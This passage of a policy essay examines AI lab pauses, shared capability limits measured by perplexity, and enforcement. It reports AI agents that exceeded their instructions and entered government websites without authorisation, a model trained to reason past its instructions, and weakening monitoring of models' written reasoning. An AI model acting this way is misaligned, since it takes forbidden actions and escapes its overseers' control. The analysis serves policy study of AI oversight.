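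In September OpenAI's chief scientist explained why he thought the company could not do this alone for long. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But he also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier. He stressed that he was not saying researchers as a group should greatly speed up. OpenAI was acting on what was good for its own position, even though Pachocki could see that this differed from what was good for everyone.

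Pachocki gave a better reason for speed, which is that people need powerful, well-behaved AI to defend them against dangerous AI. This applies most directly to cybersecurity, where he thought there was only a short time to secure critical systems. A general pause would slow defenders too, although they could keep using the models they already had.

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting that month, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. Siddiqui thought such an agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. This may have made a pause somewhat less expensive, since a company with customers waiting can use idle training chips to serve them. A laboratory without customers would still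 have to pay for its chips while earning nothing from them.

Later in September OpenAI announced another pause in training its most advanced models, after agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. It also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

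Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders can't easily measure the damage, but it was not ruinous, because OpenAI was still one of the leading developers in December. So a leader with large revenues can stop for a short time and remain a leader. The episode is weaker evidence about long pauses, and almost no evidence about whether a smaller developer could have done the same.

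### Agreeing where to stop

If a developer would lose too much by slowing down alone, developers could agree to slow down together. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers adopt shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wanted to preserve competition, which they credited with driving progress, giving people choices and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

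They suggested perplexity as the measure. Before later training makes a language model useful, developers can test how well it predicts the next fragment of a text it has never seen. The loss is a measure of its average error, and perplexity is

e^loss

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.72, rather than enmity. Roughly speaking, a perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI's loss on its own private code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

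The proposal would bind only the developers that accepted it. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They did write that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It might apply soon, since Pachocki had written in September that OpenAI's main way of monitoring its models, reading their written reasoning, was becoming less reliable.

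OpenAI published its loss figures on 22 November. Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more important (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The race model partly supports him. In the example with two teams and moderate enmity, the risk falls from 56% to 42% when teams that know only their own capability also learn each other's. With fierce enmity, the risk stays at 67%. The model also leaves out his main reason for publishing, which is that developers can't agree on a limit if none of them knows how far along the others are.

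#### Kaplan's objection to the yardstick

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He wanted to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

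A limit on loss doesn't account for what a model learns after its first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Anthropic used, according to The Rupture Brief. A limit that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o1. Kaplan warned that developers facing such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. That seems plausible, given the suspicion that rewards for finishing tasks taught Mythos 5 to reason its way past its instructions.

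Developers could also game the measure. A limit would give them a reason to make a model look worse than it is, for example by testing it on code that is unusually hard to predict. OpenAI and Anthropic currently each use their own private code, so their figures are not comparable even if both companies are honest. An outside body could solve part of this problem by testing every model on the same secret collection of text. It would have to measure the error per character, because models divide text into fragments in different ways.

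Kaplan's suggestions would apply to the same companies as OpenAI's, but he also raised the possibility of evaluators working inside them. This is an improvement, since a promise to stop is worth little if nobody can see whether a company has stopped. A company that cares only about its own advantage will keep to a limit when

d × P > G

where d is the chance that someone detects a violation, P is the penalty and G is the gain from cheating. If cheating would bring in $10 billion and the penalty is $20 billion, inspectors must catch more than half of all violations. Evaluators inside the company raise d, but they do nothing about P, which for a voluntary agreement may be only embarrassment.

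#### A limit on speed

The proposed SAFE AI Act would create a real penalty by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow and block dangerous models. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and bind developers subject to American law whether or not they agreed, including SSI if its models were powerful enough to be covered. But the act is still a discussion draft, and foreign developers could keep advancing unless their own governments adopted similar rules.

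A limit on how fast AI improves works differently from a limit on how capable it may become. A leader that reaches a fixed capability limit has to wait while its rivals catch up. If the limit later rises, they all start again from the same place. In the race model, that is the worst position for safety, because a developer with no lead takes no precautions. Altman and Brockman's plan therefore depends on requiring each developer to show adequate safeguards before moving on, since a capability limit without that requirement could delay the race and then make it closer.

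A limit on speed would make the leader's advantage last longer. A leader twice as capable as its nearest rival can pause for about eight months before the rival catches up if the rival's capability multiplies by 2.7 each year, or about 20 months if the law limits growth to 50% a year. The leader could use that time to test a model in isolation, as Bostrom now recommends, without falling behind.

But a foreign rival that ignored the limit and kept multiplying its capability by 2.7 would catch up in about 14 months, even if the leader never paused. The rule would also protect whichever developer was ahead when it took effect, even if that developer was careless. And regulators would need a measure of capability that works for every developer, which Pachocki and Kaplan are still arguing about.

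Under either kind of limit, a developer that delayed a release to test its model would lose less ground to competitors. But neither limit would reduce the disadvantage of having no customers. A company with products could keep selling its existing models during the delay and improving them with what it learned from users, while SSI would have to fund the same delay with investors' money. A rule that slowed every developer equally could therefore put the most isolated ones at a greater disadvantage, unless a government or another patron paid for their extra years of research.
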